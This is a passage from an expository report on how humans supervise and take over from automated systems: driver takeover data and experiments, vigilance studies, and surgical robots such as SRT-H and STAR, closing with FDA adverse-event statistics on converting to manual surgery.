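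Between those two values, a driver can be braking hard enough to avoid a collision while time-to-collision still falls. For example, if a driver brakes at a steady 1 metre per second squared from the start, behind a car that holds its speed, time-to-collision drops from 4 seconds to 3.9 before it recovers, and the gap stops closing with 7.5 metres to spare. That comfortable takeover would still count towards the 78.5 percent. The figure is high partly because time-to-collision is usually already falling when a driver decides to step in, so it does not mean that four takeovers in five went badly.

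The median minimum time-to-collision fell from 12.8 seconds before the takeover to 8.7 seconds after it, which is little cause for alarm. The minimum was below 2 seconds in 142 (about 4 percent) of the 3,662 takeovers that had a usable reading and took place at more than walking pace. Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 cases chosen for thin margins, violent motion or a strong reaction by the driver. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on another vehicle. Time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds in 40 percent of those 323 cases, and 17 percent of the drivers braked harder than 5 metres per second squared.

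In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the video plainly shows a car ahead that is missing from the recorded signals, appears in them late or does not match them. The error may be in the recording rather than in the driving system's detection, because the recorder has no access to what a factory system was tracking internally.

The researchers estimated that conflicts lasted a median of 2.1 seconds and that about three-quarters ended within five seconds. They counted a conflict as over when the car stopped closing on the one ahead or time-to-collision returned to its earlier level. They observed this in only 1,021 of the 2,031 cases. In 772 they lost track of the car ahead, and they assumed that those cases went the same way as the others.

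According to the study, after a driver takes over, the car should keep checking whether the driver is braking hard enough and be ready to add braking. A falling time-to-collision would be a poor trigger by itself because it doesn't account for the braking already under way.

### What the looming model adds

These measurements describe what happened after drivers stepped in. To study why they stepped in, Wang and Zhou used looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. It is the inverse of time-to-collision, so 5 metres per second across 20 metres gives 0.25 per second. They took a formula for car-following from 1961 and fitted it to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same car. On average, drivers braked at

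$$a = 3.21\; v^{0.74}\, s^{-0.22}\, \Lambda$$

where *v* is the driver's own speed and Λ the looming about a third of a second earlier. In the example, a driver travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) would brake at 3.8 metres per second squared. At half that speed, the same gap and closing speed would produce only 2.3. After the 1.2 seconds of delay, the driver at 72 km/h would need a much firmer 5.9 to match the formula. For drivers whose data had played no part in the fitting, the formula predicted the gap over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.3 metres, or 1.8 if it also had to guess what the car ahead would do.

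The researchers then applied the formula to the period before the takeover, when the system was driving. Starting from the car's actual position and speed one second earlier, they calculated how a human would have driven during that second. If the actual looming was higher than the calculated looming, they called the difference excess looming. For example, if a car is closing at 5 metres per second on a gap of 20 metres, and the simulated human would have slowed to a closing speed of 4.8, the excess is about 0.01.

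Each additional 0.01 raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20 percent, with a 95 percent range of 11 to 31 percent. The effect remained after adjusting for the looming itself, so drivers seem to react to more than how close the danger is. They are more likely to step in when the car is not braking the way a person would. Drivers may judge whether the system is about to act by comparing the car's braking with their own habits. If so, a system that brakes later than people do will provoke takeovers even when it would have stopped in time, and one that brakes early may provoke fewer.

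The data do not fully support that reading. Adding excess looming only slightly raised the probability of correctly picking which of two moments led to a disengagement, from 0.756 to 0.765. Other car-following formulas did about as well, as did a general-purpose statistical model that had the car's recent motion but no theory of human braking. The model with excess looming also could not reliably anticipate takeovers. When set to raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the closing episodes where the system stayed on, it flagged 48 percent of the disengagements, and only 29 percent at least a second ahead.

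### Whose driving, and which hazards

The drivers in ADAS-TO are volunteers, and people who install their own driving software probably know its weaknesses better than most owners do. Some drivers contributed far more clips than others, but the link between excess looming and takeovers held without the five who contributed the most.

The role of learning in the takeovers is harder to determine, because factory systems, which account for about two-thirds of the clips, use machine learning to varying degrees, and a cruise control that follows fixed rules can also brake late. A comparison of openpilot with factory cruise control in part of the analysis was too uncertain to show a difference.

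ADAS-TO also has no camera on the driver, so researchers can't tell whether someone who took over had been watching the road all along or had just glanced up from a phone. According to Wang and Zhou, the earlier MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology study gathered long-term data from 122 participants over 511,000 miles, and researchers used it to examine where drivers were looking around Autopilot disengagements. The MIT team published its account in 2019, so its drivers were supervising much older software than those in ADAS-TO. ADAS-TO has three times as many drivers and a far wider range of cars, but it keeps only 20 seconds around each takeover, so nobody can use it to calculate how often drivers step in.

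Those hours also include the hazards that drivers missed. If a driver overlooks a stopped car and the system brakes for it, or the other car moves away in time, the system stays on, so no clip exists. In the San Antonio crash, the driver never reacted, so ADAS-TO would have had nothing to record before the impact.

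## Experiments on how fast and how well people take over

Experiments can capture the missed hazards that road recordings leave out. Because researchers stage each hazard, they know exactly when it appears and see the people who never respond as well as those who do. The drawback is that the experiments usually take place in a driving simulator, and occasionally on a closed test track, rather than on open roads.

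### What participants do and what researchers time

In many experiments, a simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else, then signals the participant to take over. In a typical example, *Highly automated driving* (December 2025), participants could read a text on a side screen until a sound and a visual alert signalled them to take over. They then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the steering wheel or push a button on it.

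In other experiments, participants are supposed to watch the road, as with a Level 2 system, and get no alert. Hussain, Large and Harvey define a silent failure as one in which the system cannot operate but does not detect this, so the driver has to notice without help.

Researchers start timing at the alert or, if there is none, when the hazard appears. They record when the participant looks at the road, puts a hand on the wheel, and first brakes or steers. The takeover time is the time to that first braking or steering action. Many teams count an action only if it reaches 2 degrees of steering or 10 percent of the brake pedal's travel, while others accept any input. Drivers in everyday traffic often get no alert, so Wang and Zhou timed their takeovers from the moment the system switched off.

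In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people supervised a simulated car that reached the limit of its steering in a bend. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, including the time to reach for the wheel. Although these reactions were reasonably fast, all 32 people drifted into the oncoming lane.

A quick takeover can be a bad one, so researchers also measure the quality of the manoeuvre, such as how hard the driver brakes or swerves and how low the time-to-collision falls. In several of the experiments reviewed by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered violently.

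### What changes takeover time

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. To isolate causes, the researchers compared conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Studies |
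|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | 5 or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | 5 or fewer |
| Visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Driver can anticipate the alert | −0.54 s | 5 or fewer |
| An alert instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
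| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only alert | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |

Age made no clear difference, even though some of the studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may be less inclined to delay taking over.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, because they use it to check mirrors or sit up properly. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with 3 seconds available took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects how much time the experimenters allowed, so an engineer cannot put it into the time condition as a human constant.

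The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It starts from 2.15 seconds for an urgent situation with a sound alert and a visual task, and multiplies this by a factor for each complication. Holding a device multiplies it by 1.26, and having to deal with other road users by 1.20. A driver with both complications would need

$$2.15 \times 1.26 \times 1.20 = 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

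In this model, holding a device, by itself, adds only 0.56 seconds to the takeover time in the urgent case, less than half the figure in the table. Both methods still show that phones slow people down.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Drivers under no time pressure vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to read a newspaper or monitor the system, and to take over when prompted. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Reading made their responses slower and more variable. Requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, so the drivers are unlikely to have forgotten that one was coming.

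The driver who took 25.7 seconds could probably have been faster in an emergency. But a car that allowed every driver ten seconds for a planned handover would have given this driver control before they were ready.

A collision depends on whether the particular driver takes over too slowly, so the spread of takeover times matters as well as the average. Suppose that takeover times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.36 (an invented figure) and follow a lognormal curve, which is skewed towards long times. About 64 drivers in 1,000 then need more than 5 seconds, 13 need more than 7, and one or two need more than 10. If a better alert cut the average by half a second without changing the standard deviation, 43 in 1,000 would still need more than 5 seconds. Halving the standard deviation without changing the average would reduce that to 5 in 1,000.

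Experiments are badly suited to finding these drivers. Many of the studies had about 20 participants, and with the invented figures above, a group of 20 has a 78 percent chance of containing nobody who needs more than 7 seconds. The average also leaves out participants who never respond, because they have no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also tended to have a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82), so averages give some information about the slowest drivers. They warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a safe time limit, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

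Schwarz and Gaspar report in *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness* that the three drivers who took longest to look back at the road could not regain control before they collided with the hazard.

Giving every driver much more time to take over also has a drawback. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review from June 2026, warns that drivers may mistake an alert that comes far too early for a false alarm.

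### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Drivers who were slow to take over in these experiments had often been looking at something else, but a test-track study in Sweden showed that people can also crash while looking straight at the obstacle. In that study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three experiments. This finding comes from 76 of them, whose responses Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed second by second in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

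Each participant supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h as it followed another car. A person in the back seat controlled the Volvo so that it seemed to drive itself, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits and that they might have to steer or brake, for example for objects in the lane. Reminders appeared when participants looked away too much.

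Then the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h, it would reach the object in 3.1 seconds, so participants had 1.7 seconds to begin ordinary braking, or somewhat longer to begin steering around it. They had also glimpsed the object from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it.

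Twenty-one of the 76 participants hit the object. None of the 21 braked, about half never steered, and about a third never touched the wheel. Yet all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

Requiring hands on the wheel did not noticeably reduce crashes. Of the 30 participants with that rule, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. But the groups were small, and the 95 percent range for the difference runs from 17 percentage points fewer crashes with the rule to 25 points more, so the rule could still have a useful benefit. Keeping hands on the wheel may also matter more when the failure is in the steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hussain and colleagues that drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel.

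The drivers who crashed had all trusted the car to handle the obstacle, according to ratings they gave afterwards. Of the 46 participants with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust or the 4 in between did. Both trust groups noticed something unusual at about the same point, typically 7 to 8 seconds before they reached the object. The low-trust group then steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust group only 1.1 seconds before. In terms of the time condition, $t_{notice}$ was similar in both groups, but $t_{decide}$ was longer in the high-trust group because those drivers were waiting for the car to act.

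Participants rated their trust after the event, so some may have reported high trust because they had just crashed. The most plausible explanation is still that the people who crashed were waiting for the car to act. Nearly all of them said they had expected it to, and it is hard to see why else someone would watch an obstacle approach without braking.

Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, these participants looked, but they did not expect to have to act. An eye-tracking camera would have rated them attentive, though it might have identified some of them earlier, since about 70 percent of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the preceding half hour.

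Drivers also respond late when they know the car will not react to hazards. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues put 48 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds and told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. When driving manually, most participants reacted to a pedestrian or an oncoming car before it became dangerous. When supervising the automation, they tended to react only once it was dangerous. Expecting the car to act cannot by itself explain the delay, but the instructions might. Participants were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to delay switching it off.

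### Forty minutes of watching

Vigilance experiments measure how well people keep detecting rare events as time passes. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants watched for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. By the end they detected 30 percent fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly. They also found the task stressful, which suggests they were trying and not just bored.

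More recent results are similar but less dramatic. *Mind the road*, from March 2025, compared partial automation with manual driving in a simulator. Overall, the speed of people's responses to hazards did not change significantly over time, but responses became slightly slower under automation and stayed about the same in manual driving. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, tested a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan on real roads. Performance on a detection task fell over time, and fell further when the cars were steering themselves.

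Hancock argues that experimenters cause the decline by giving people an artificial monitoring task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review from September 2025, replies that similar declines occur in surveillance and military monitoring. The on-road result from Biondi and colleagues is only partial evidence against Hancock's view, because their drivers were still doing a detection task that ordinary drivers don't have. The decline is probably real, but the figure of 30 percent in 40 minutes comes from one simulator task.

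### Reminders, alerts, breaks and instructions

Many cars now use reminders to keep drivers attentive. *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025) followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned the sequence of reminders and found gaps when they could do other things. In effect, they were learning to satisfy the monitoring system. A one-hour laboratory session would probably have missed this, because the drivers needed time to learn the pattern. The BlueCruise driver in San Antonio, whose brief glances kept resetting the warning, may or may not have learned to do so in the same way.

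An alert can work very well if the system can give one in time. In her thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) tested an automated car that asked drivers to take over before they met the same kind of obstacle as in the Swedish study. None of them crashed, compared with 28 percent of those who had been supervising. The groups differed in more than the alert, since drivers of the automated car did not have to supervise it, and the request made clear that they now had to drive. An alert is also possible only if the car detects that it needs help, and the supervised Volvo supposedly had not detected the obstacle.

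In Pipkorn's experiments, drivers who had taken over also looked at the road less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after the request. Takeover time does not measure this, because a driver can be in full control of the car while still looking at the dashboard.

Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, gave some drivers occasional breaks with a task unrelated to driving. These drivers' vigilance declined less than that of drivers without such breaks. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that other tasks slow a takeover. A short break may keep a driver alert for the next half hour but still delay the takeover by a second if the hazard arrives during the break.

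Telling people about a fault does not reliably prepare them for it. In the 32-person simulator study that tested steering in a bend, the car also braked for no reason. Half the participants had read about this fault in instructions modelled on real manuals. Yet 25 of the 32 failed to override the braking with the accelerator, including at least nine of the 16 who had read about it.

### Novices and experts supervising a robot

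Most takeover experiments recruit ordinary drivers, who are all moderately experienced at driving. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) instead compared people with very different amounts of experience. The 27 participants supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 knew something about robotics or AI, and 5 had substantial experience.

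In each tunnel the robot eventually ran into difficulty, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone watched the same recorded run up to that moment. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next and measured how much of the tunnel it explored.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to visible signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experts knew the robot often freed itself, so they waited until close to the planned failure point, ten seconds after it got stuck. Experts also pointed the robot away from the trouble, whereas some novices sent it into the narrow tunnel where it would get stuck.

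The robot explored more after help from experts or from the middle group than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference. Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the middle group gave 4.2. (Only 19 people answered this question.)

On the test track, the people who stepped in early avoided the crash, but in the tunnels stepping in early gained nothing. The results differ because a robot stuck against a wall loses only some time while its operator waits to see whether it recovers, whereas a driver who waits 60 metres from an obstacle risks a crash.

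All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most wanted the robot to ask for help rather than having to decide when to step in. The researchers describe this preference as especially strong among novices, but also report that expertise had no significant effect on it.

A robot can ask for help only if it detects that it has a problem. In one tunnel, the robot never got stuck, but it went back down a long passage it had already explored and ignored a short new one. Few participants noticed, and overall the robot did better in that tunnel without human help. A robot that registers a wasted trip as progress would presumably not have asked for help, just as a Waymo that misreads a scene with high confidence does not send a question.

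The findings on expertise are tentative because only five experts took part and the analysis overstates the certainty of the differences. It treats 108 runs as independent, although 27 people made four runs each. Allowing only one intervention per run may also have encouraged experts to save it.

### From the laboratory to real cars and other sectors

Participants almost certainly take over faster because they know that they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen within the hour. Zhang and colleagues found that a second takeover was about a second quicker than the first, and that being able to anticipate the alert saved half a second. In 92 of their 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the times come from practised participants. A driver who meets a silent failure on the road after a year without one is unpractised and not expecting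 it.

Long experience without a failure also makes waiting for the car more reasonable. By a standard rule of thumb from probability theory, someone who starts with no opinion and then sees a system succeed *n* times without failing should put the chance of failure next time at

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

That is about 5 percent after 20 successes and 0.05 percent after 2,000. Half an hour on a test track allows few successes, so expectation may well be a bigger problem for owners than for the Swedish participants.

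The absence of danger may have the opposite effect by making people respond less urgently. A simulator also lacks the forces a driver feels in a moving car. On test tracks and public roads, Pipkorn found no sign of the severe delays that simulator studies had reported after automated driving. She attributes the difference partly to the setting and partly to the automated systems that the simulator studies assumed. Only 5 of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a set of real-car tests from September 2025, does not settle the matter, because its drivers were young and attentive, which made their takeover times somewhat short.

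In the Swedish crashes, participants hit the rubbish bag 13 times out of 46 and the inflatable car 8 times out of 30, which is nearly the same rate. If the main cause had been that they didn't mind hitting a rubbish bag, they should have hit it much more often than the car.

The comparisons between conditions therefore apply to real cars better than the times themselves do. Holding a phone very likely slows a takeover on the road too, but car designers should not rely on the figure of 2.72 seconds.

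The times apply even less to a chemical plant, where an operator may have 20 minutes and has to diagnose a fault rather than grab a wheel. The reasoning about slow responders still applies, and safety engineers already use it. The British fuel-storage guidance gives the probability that an operator fails to respond properly within 10 or 40 minutes, rather than an average response time. It is harder to test whether operators also watch a fault develop without stepping in because they expect the controller to correct it, since real emergencies in a plant may be years apart.

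## Surgical and clinical robots in laboratory trials and incident reports

Surgeons use robots in almost a quarter of US operations, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). They control nearly all of these robots throughout the operation.

Experimental surgical robots choose their own movements while the surgeon supervises, much as a driver supervises a Level 2 car, and has to judge when to step in. Almost all the evidence on how this works comes from laboratory tests on organs from dead animals or, less often, on live animals.

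### How SRT-H takes a correction

The best-known of these robots is Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (SRT-H), from Johns Hopkins and Stanford. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a da Vinci robot trained to carry out the middle part of a gallbladder removal by itself. The robot puts three plastic clips on the artery that supplies the gallbladder and three on the bile duct, then cuts each between its clips.

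SRT-H has two learned policies, a high-level one that gives instructions in English and a low-level one that turns them into movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the high-level policy takes in the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, every three seconds. It produces a task instruction ("place second clip on left tube"), a corrective instruction ("move right arm to the right") and a flag that marks whether the robot needs correcting. If the flag is on, the low-level policy follows the corrective instruction. Otherwise, it follows the task instruction. It combines the instruction with images from the endoscope and the robot's wrist cameras to generate about two seconds of movement.

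A surgeon can correct the robot without taking the controls. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example of a spoken correction, and ZME Science reports that touchscreen commands also work. If a correction fails, the surgeon can stop the robot and finish by hand.

To train the robot, people recorded about 17 hours of operating on 34 pig gallbladders. In some recordings, they deliberately set up an error, such as a missed grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover, to prepare it for its own mistakes.

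Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H outside the body on eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen before. It completed all 17 tasks on every gallbladder. Mezha's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years* reports an average of just over five minutes per gallbladder. SRT-H corrected itself six times per operation on average. Videos on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), show some of these corrections. In one, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to a single tube. In others, the clip applier overshoots or the grasper misses the gallbladder.

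The researchers also tested versions of SRT-H without corrective instructions, without wrist cameras, without an extra round of training for the high-level policy, and with a single policy instead of two. They found that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from bad positions. Recovery matters because the tasks are done in sequence, and a single unrecovered error spoils the operation. A robot that got each task right 98 percent of the time would complete all 17 in only 71 percent of operations.

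SRT-H was nearly 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were smoother. The comparison included only one surgeon, and both surgeon and robot made the movements without clipping or cutting so that they could work on the same tissue. Some of the slowness was deliberate. Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins group, told Science Friday that the team ran the robot "quite slow so we can intervene if something happens."

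### Eight runs without a human correction

Nobody had to intervene in the eight runs, although the robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, which is normally a nurse's job. The Robot Report, drawing on the university's announcement, describes the robot as responding to voice commands during the operation. That is hard to reconcile with the lack of intervention, so the voice commands were probably used in training or in separate demonstrations.

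The trial is therefore evidence that the robot seldom needs help, but not that a surgeon can help it effectively. With only eight runs, the robot could need rescuing in up to 31 percent of operations and still have produced this result by luck, by the same calculation as for the three Waymo cars in the freeway closure. A rate that high would be unacceptable without a surgeon standing by. The conditions were also easier than in a patient, since a gallbladder on a bench does not bleed or move with breathing.

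The high-level policy chose the right task instruction 97 percent of the time, set the correction flag properly 95 percent of the time, and picked the right correction from 18 options 70 percent of the time. It makes about 100 decisions in five minutes, so if its accuracy in the trial matched those figures, it gave about three wrong task instructions and set about five wrong flags per operation. Since all eight operations succeeded, most of these errors must have been harmless, or the policy must have reversed them a few seconds later.

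This is good engineering, but it makes supervision harder. A surgeon who has watched the robot recover hundreds of times has good reason to wait for it to correct itself when it next reaches for the wrong tube. The drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track were similarly waiting for the car to act. A misplaced clip can also be harder to undo than a missed grasp.

Speed then decides whether a spoken correction comes in time. Suppose that the clip applier is 12 millimetres from the wrong tube and approaching at 3 millimetres per second, which leaves 4 seconds. The surgeon takes 1 second to notice, 1 to decide and 1.5 to speak. If the robot completes its current two-second movement before it obeys, the correction takes effect after 5.5 seconds, which is too late. A stop button that takes half a second to press and works at once would need only 2.5 seconds. At half the speed, the surgeon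 has 8 seconds. The movement in progress then takes 4 seconds to complete, so the spoken correction takes effect after 7.5, just in time. (All of these numbers are invented.)

According to ZME Science, the team is looking at ways for the robot to estimate its uncertainty and flag when it is high. This would remove some of the surgeon's guesswork, as long as the robot doesn't report low uncertainty when it is wrong.

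### STAR and its operator

An earlier robot from Krieger's group, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), relied more on its operator. In 2022 it stitched together two ends of intestine in four live pigs by keyhole surgery. STAR mostly followed rules written by engineers rather than a learned policy, so it is included here as a historical comparison.

The surgical robot STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* says a person approved the plan before the robot did the sewing. An older version had operated on a live pig, but only through a large incision and with a lot of human guidance.

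In the live pigs, STAR placed 66.28 percent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. There were 0.34 "suture hesitancies", or needle repositionings, per stitch. Both figures are consistent with 57 correct first attempts out of 86. They don't distinguish the robot's own retries from the operator's adjustments. If the operator made adjustments only at these hesitancies, they affected at most about one stitch in three.

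If a join takes 20 stitches and STAR has a 0.66 chance of getting each one right at the first attempt, the chance of getting them all right is 0.66 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 4,000. STAR will therefore almost always need at least one correction, whether by a person or a machine. Even so, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that, in a controlled setting, STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced and sized than those of expert surgeons. SRT-H needed correcting about as often, six times in 17 tasks, but it made the corrections itself.

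Requiring approval of a plan gives the surgeon time to think, but in soft tissue the plan can become outdated before the stitch is made. SRT-H reassesses the tissue every three seconds, so it can follow movement, but the surgeon has no fixed plan to check.

### Learned policies in live animals

Two animal studies published in September 2026 recorded what people did while a system with learned components was working. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on recordings of surgeons removing the appendix from live rabbits, then had a two-armed robot operate on four other rabbits, using an electrically heated instrument to cut. The robot completed three of the four operations. In those three, the surgeon did not touch the instruments from the first approach to the end of the cut, which took between 15 and 34 seconds.

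In the fourth rabbit, a robot arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control. An interlock with a fixed limit on the robot's joints, rather than the surgeon, stopped the robot before the policy could do anything, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive and apparently healthy a week later.

In the other three operations, the surgeon also pressed a key to announce each phase: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutter, or cutting. The policy needs the current phase as an input. A vision system was supposed to detect it, but in the live animals its output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6 percent of the time. In a simulator, the robot got as far as closing its jaws on the tissue in 81 percent of attempts when it was given the correct phase, and in 25 percent when it relied on a vision system trained on the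 surgeons' recordings.

The robot therefore needed a few key presses to work. Those three operations should not be counted as free of intervention, and Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. The robot can also act on wrong advice, as the Waymo did when it passed the school bus in Austin. If the surgeon signals the cutting phase too early, the policy acts on that signal, although other safeguards may still block the heat.

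A human takeover can also bring risks. Yee and colleagues measured how far the instruments strayed from the entry holes in the rabbit's abdomen, where sideways pressure can injure the animal. The error never exceeded 0.84 millimetres under the policy, but it exceeded the 5-millimetre safety threshold that day while people were steering the robot. They may have been doing harder work, such as positioning the arms, so the two results are not directly comparable.

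Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, automated a less dangerous job, holding the camera. Their robot recognises what the surgeon is doing and moves the endoscope to suit, while the surgeon operates by hand. They tried it during complete kidney removals in two live pigs:

| | Expert surgeon | Less experienced surgeon |
|---|---|---|
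| Years of clinical experience | 27 | 5 |
| Length of operation | 16.2 min | 35.4 min |
| Manual corrections of the view | 0 | 4 |
| Share of time without human involvement | 90.8% | 76.6% |

With the expert, people stepped in only to wipe the lens. With the less experienced surgeon, the pig's bowel swelled, partly because of how the surgeon handled it. The robot mistook the bowel for connective tissue and wrongly moved the camera. People were involved for about 8 minutes of that operation. If the four corrections account for most of that time, each took up to 2 minutes, including recovery.

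Each surgeon did only one operation, so the difference may come from the pigs rather than the surgeons. But Gao and colleagues plausibly suggest that the expert worked in a standard way that matched what the robot had learned. If so, a learned assistant is least reliable for the surgeons who most need one. These surgeons get into unusual situations more often, and then have to correct the robot while also dealing with the situation.

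Another approach gives the surgeon control over when the robot moves. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic assistant trained to hold the bowel out of the way. The surgeon points to a spot with an instrument. The robot grasps the bowel there, waits until the surgeon has grasped the other end, and then pulls. It succeeded in 80 percent of 15 trials on pig bowel outside the body. The researchers also ran it in live pigs but reported no counts of successes or interventions. When they trained a large general-purpose model for the same job, it often started to pull before it had a grip or before the surgeon was ready, so the surgeon could not rely on the pause as a safeguard.

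There is even less evidence from patients. *Unleashing the Potential* describes the first use in people of a robot that automatically performs part of an aortic repair, following a human-made plan. It reports 100 percent technical success in a small group. That rate doesn't show how often doctors intervened, because operations they rescued may also count as successes.

### When stopping is not safe

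Driverless cars have a minimal risk condition, and most of the time a parked car is a reasonable one. Surgery has no single equivalent, because the safest way to stop depends on what the instruments are doing. The following cases, based on SRT-H's operation, are illustrations rather than recorded events:

| When the robot stops | If it holds still | If it lets go and withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| The clip applier is next to the artery | Safe for a while | Safe |
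| A clip is half closed on the artery | The clip doesn't seal the artery, and each breath pulls on it | The clip may slip off or fall into the abdomen |
| The scissors are partway through an artery with a missing clip | The artery bleeds, and the scissors are in the way | The artery bleeds, but the surgeon can reach it |
| The grasper is holding the gallbladder up | The view stays clear | The gallbladder drops and may hide the bleeding |

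Holding still is best when a robot arm's grasper is supporting something, but withdrawing may be best when an arm's scissors are blocking access. If both happen at once, an emergency stop that treats the two arms alike will be wrong for one of them. Even a frozen instrument moves relative to the patient's tissue, which shifts with every breath.

Cutting off the heat is a separate decision. In the rabbit study, the robot could heat the instrument only if five conditions were met, including a closed jaw and a switch under the operator's control. This rule prevents burns from an open instrument, but cutting the heat halfway through can leave a vessel partly sealed.

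In a car, the time condition usually ends when the car stops, but in surgery a stop may only start another one, which lasts until someone controls the bleeding. Suppose that a cut artery loses 30 millilitres of blood a minute. If a surgeon is already at the console of a da Vinci robot and can take over the same instruments in 10 seconds, the patient loses 5 millilitres in that time. If the robot itself has failed and the team needs 3 minutes to remove it and insert other instruments, the loss is 90 millilitres. An adult can easily tolerate that loss, but the blood may well cover the artery that the surgeon has to find.

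A robot should therefore avoid starting an irreversible step unless it can finish the step or a surgeon is ready to do so. A good time to ask for approval is before the first clip, when a pause does almost no harm. There is hardly any point in asking between closing the scissors and opening them again.

### How teams convert to manual surgery

Hospitals have long experience of abandoning a robot in the middle of an operation. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. These cases serve as a comparison for learning-based control, since the robots were conventional ones steered by a surgeon, and the faults were in the machinery rather than in a learned policy.

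In 780 of the reports (7.3 percent), the team converted, which means that it continued with ordinary keyhole or open surgery. In 334 it restarted the robot, and in 270 it postponed the operation. What the team did depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Reports | Restarted | Converted | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 43% | 62% | 25% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 19% | 53% | 34% |
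| Instrument moves without a command or fails to respond | 1,078 | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Broken pieces fall into the patient | 1,557 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Sparks or burnt instrument covers | 1,111 | 0.2% | 2% | 0% |

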